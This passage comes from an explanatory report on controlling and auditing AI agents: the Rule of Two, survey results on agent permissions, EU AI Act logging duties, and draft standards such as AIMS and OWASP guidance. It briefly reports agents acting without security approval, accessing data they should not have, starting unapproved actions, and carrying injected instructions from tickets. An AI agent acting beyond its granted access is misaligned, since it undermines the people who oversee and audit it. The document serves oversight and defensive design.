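s = 1 / (1 − φ)

Here φ is the share of the forbidden combination that the session would have. Suppose the firm forbids the combination in Meta's Rule of Two: untrusted input, sensitive data, and a way to communicate or change things. The multiplier is 1.5 for a session with one of these and 3 for a session with two. The system always refuses to let a session have all three.

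Returning a permission does not reset the multiplier, because hostile text from a ticket the support agent has read may remain in the model's context. The session therefore keeps the "untrusted input" property until it ends and the system discards its context. This would protect customer records, but it would also stop the support agent from emailing an answer that draws on both the ticket and the customer's record. The proposal is a research agenda, and Parkinson and colleagues leave open how well it would work in practice.

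### What organisations say they can see

Many organisations are more confident about their agents than their records justify. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers in which 84% claimed visibility into how AI systems access data and other systems, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. At least 35% of respondents therefore claimed visibility but did not say they could audit every action.

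The 49% may be too high. Respondents assessed their own organisations, and some may have counted the agent's own log as a full audit record, although Dai and colleagues found none that an outsider could check independently. Some respondents may have gateways or other independent records, but their answers can't show that those records are complete.

Zorz gives several other results:

| Survey result | Share of respondents |
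|---|---|
| AI now takes actions that needed human approval a year ago | 70% |
| At least one AI-related security issue or warning sign in the past year | about 75% |
| Deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards | 62% |
| Would let an agent change a production environment without anyone checking its work | about 30% |
| Named explicit limits on an agent's permitted actions as one of their two main controls | about 25% |

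Explicit limits came last among the controls, although most respondents agreed that restricting AI's access matters more than predicting every threat. Some of the other 75% may have such limits but consider other controls more important. But unless an organisation writes down what an agent may do, an auditor has no access claim to check.

About a quarter of respondents had seen an agent connect to a system without security approval. Similar shares had seen one access data it shouldn't have, or start an unapproved action. These categories don't separate agents that overstepped on their own from those that followed injected instructions. The results therefore support concern about access but are little evidence of how often injected instructions spread.

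In the article, Raghu Nandakumara, an executive at the security company Illumio, says the limits are missing because it is hard to define what a new agent should do, and because firms that plan to restrict an agent once they understand it better rarely do so. His explanation is plausible, but the exact percentages deserve some caution because companies that sell security products have an interest in such results.

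### What the EU AI Act requires

External rules are starting to require better records. Under Article 12 of the EU AI Act, high-risk AI systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. An amending regulation of 8 July 2026 revised the dates, and Zhao explains that the duty applies from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to the regulated products covered by Annex I.

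Whether the Act covers an agent depends on the agent's use or the product it belongs to, so a support agent may fall outside the Act even if it has broad access to customer records. Where Article 12 applies, it requires a system to record events but does not specify which records are needed to settle a particular claim, or who or what should write them.

Article 14 also requires that human overseers be able to understand a system's limitations and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Zhao points out that a log of approvals doesn't prove that they can do either. The authorization server can have a perfect record of valid grants even if the firm's engineer approves every production change within two seconds.

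Zhao therefore suggests that people approve a defined batch of actions in advance instead of confirming each one. One grant could list several documents that the agent may send to one recipient. The auditor can still check every email against the grant, and the user clicks through fewer prompts. Too broad a batch would bring back the original problem, so the grant must name every argument that determines an action's effect.

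### Drafts and guidance on agent records

The most relevant technical draft is the IETF's *AI Identity Management System* (AIMS), whose first two authors are again Kasselman and Lombardo. AIMS requires tamper-evident audit records containing at least seven specified fields. These include the action the agent requested but not the arguments that determine its effect, so a record could meet the minimum by stating that the agent sent an email without naming the recipient.

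In its Top 10 for Agentic Applications, the software-security group OWASP asks firms to log those arguments. Zhao compared these and other documents as they stood in September 2026.

| Document | Status in September 2026 | What it contributes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 12 | Law, with duties starting in 2027 and 2028 | Requires high-risk systems to support logging | Which records would settle a claim |
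| IETF AIMS | Working-group draft, with no legal force | Grants, tamper-evident records and minimum fields | Effect-setting arguments, and the policy each firm must supply |
| OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications | Published December 2025 | Asks for effect-setting arguments in logs | Which records would settle a claim |
| NIST AI 300-1 | Initial public draft from July | Templates for documenting datasets and models | Whole systems, including approval controls |
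| NIST AI 200-2 | Initial public draft from August | A framework for evaluating AI systems | Whether a test result carries over to a new deployment |

Two logging standards were also close to completion. ISO/IEC 24970 had been at the final-draft stage since 28 August, and the European standard prEN 18229-1 was under approval.

None of the five documents in the table settles either of the firm's claims. AIMS and OWASP's guidance together would provide much of the evidence for the access policy, A-1, because a log could then contain both the grants and the arguments of each call. The firm would still need evidence that every call was logged. If a customer asked what the agents could reach, the firm would also need to analyse its configuration, because logs cover only what the agents did reach.

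Like the propagation policy, F-1, AIMS does not accept a click in the agent's own interface as authorization, but it lets each firm decide whether production changes need approval. F-1 requires five logs. Even if the firm kept all of them, they could not settle the original claim about every ticket that someone might write.

Zhao proposes three additions for the people who write these standards:

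1. Documentation should identify the version of each control that decides whether an agent's action takes effect, such as an approval step.
2. Each approval should name the exact arguments it covers, and the minimum audit fields should include those arguments.
3. Every class of consequential action should have a named second writer, and the firm should routinely compare that record with the agent's own.

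The third addition would most obviously have helped in the police case, if someone had made the comparison promptly. A network gateway could have recorded every form submission from each test that could act on outside websites, and a daily check of those records against the list of permitted sites could have flagged the tip by 19 July.

Nandakumara told Zorz that firms are expected to name a person accountable for the results of AI, both under the UK's regime for senior managers in finance and by APRA, Australia's financial regulator. That gives a customer someone to hold responsible after a harmful change, but it doesn't show which systems the agent can reach. Buyers can ask for evidence of that before they sign a contract. Zhao advises them to have the vendor name the writer of each record, and to ask whether they or an auditor they appoint can obtain the records.
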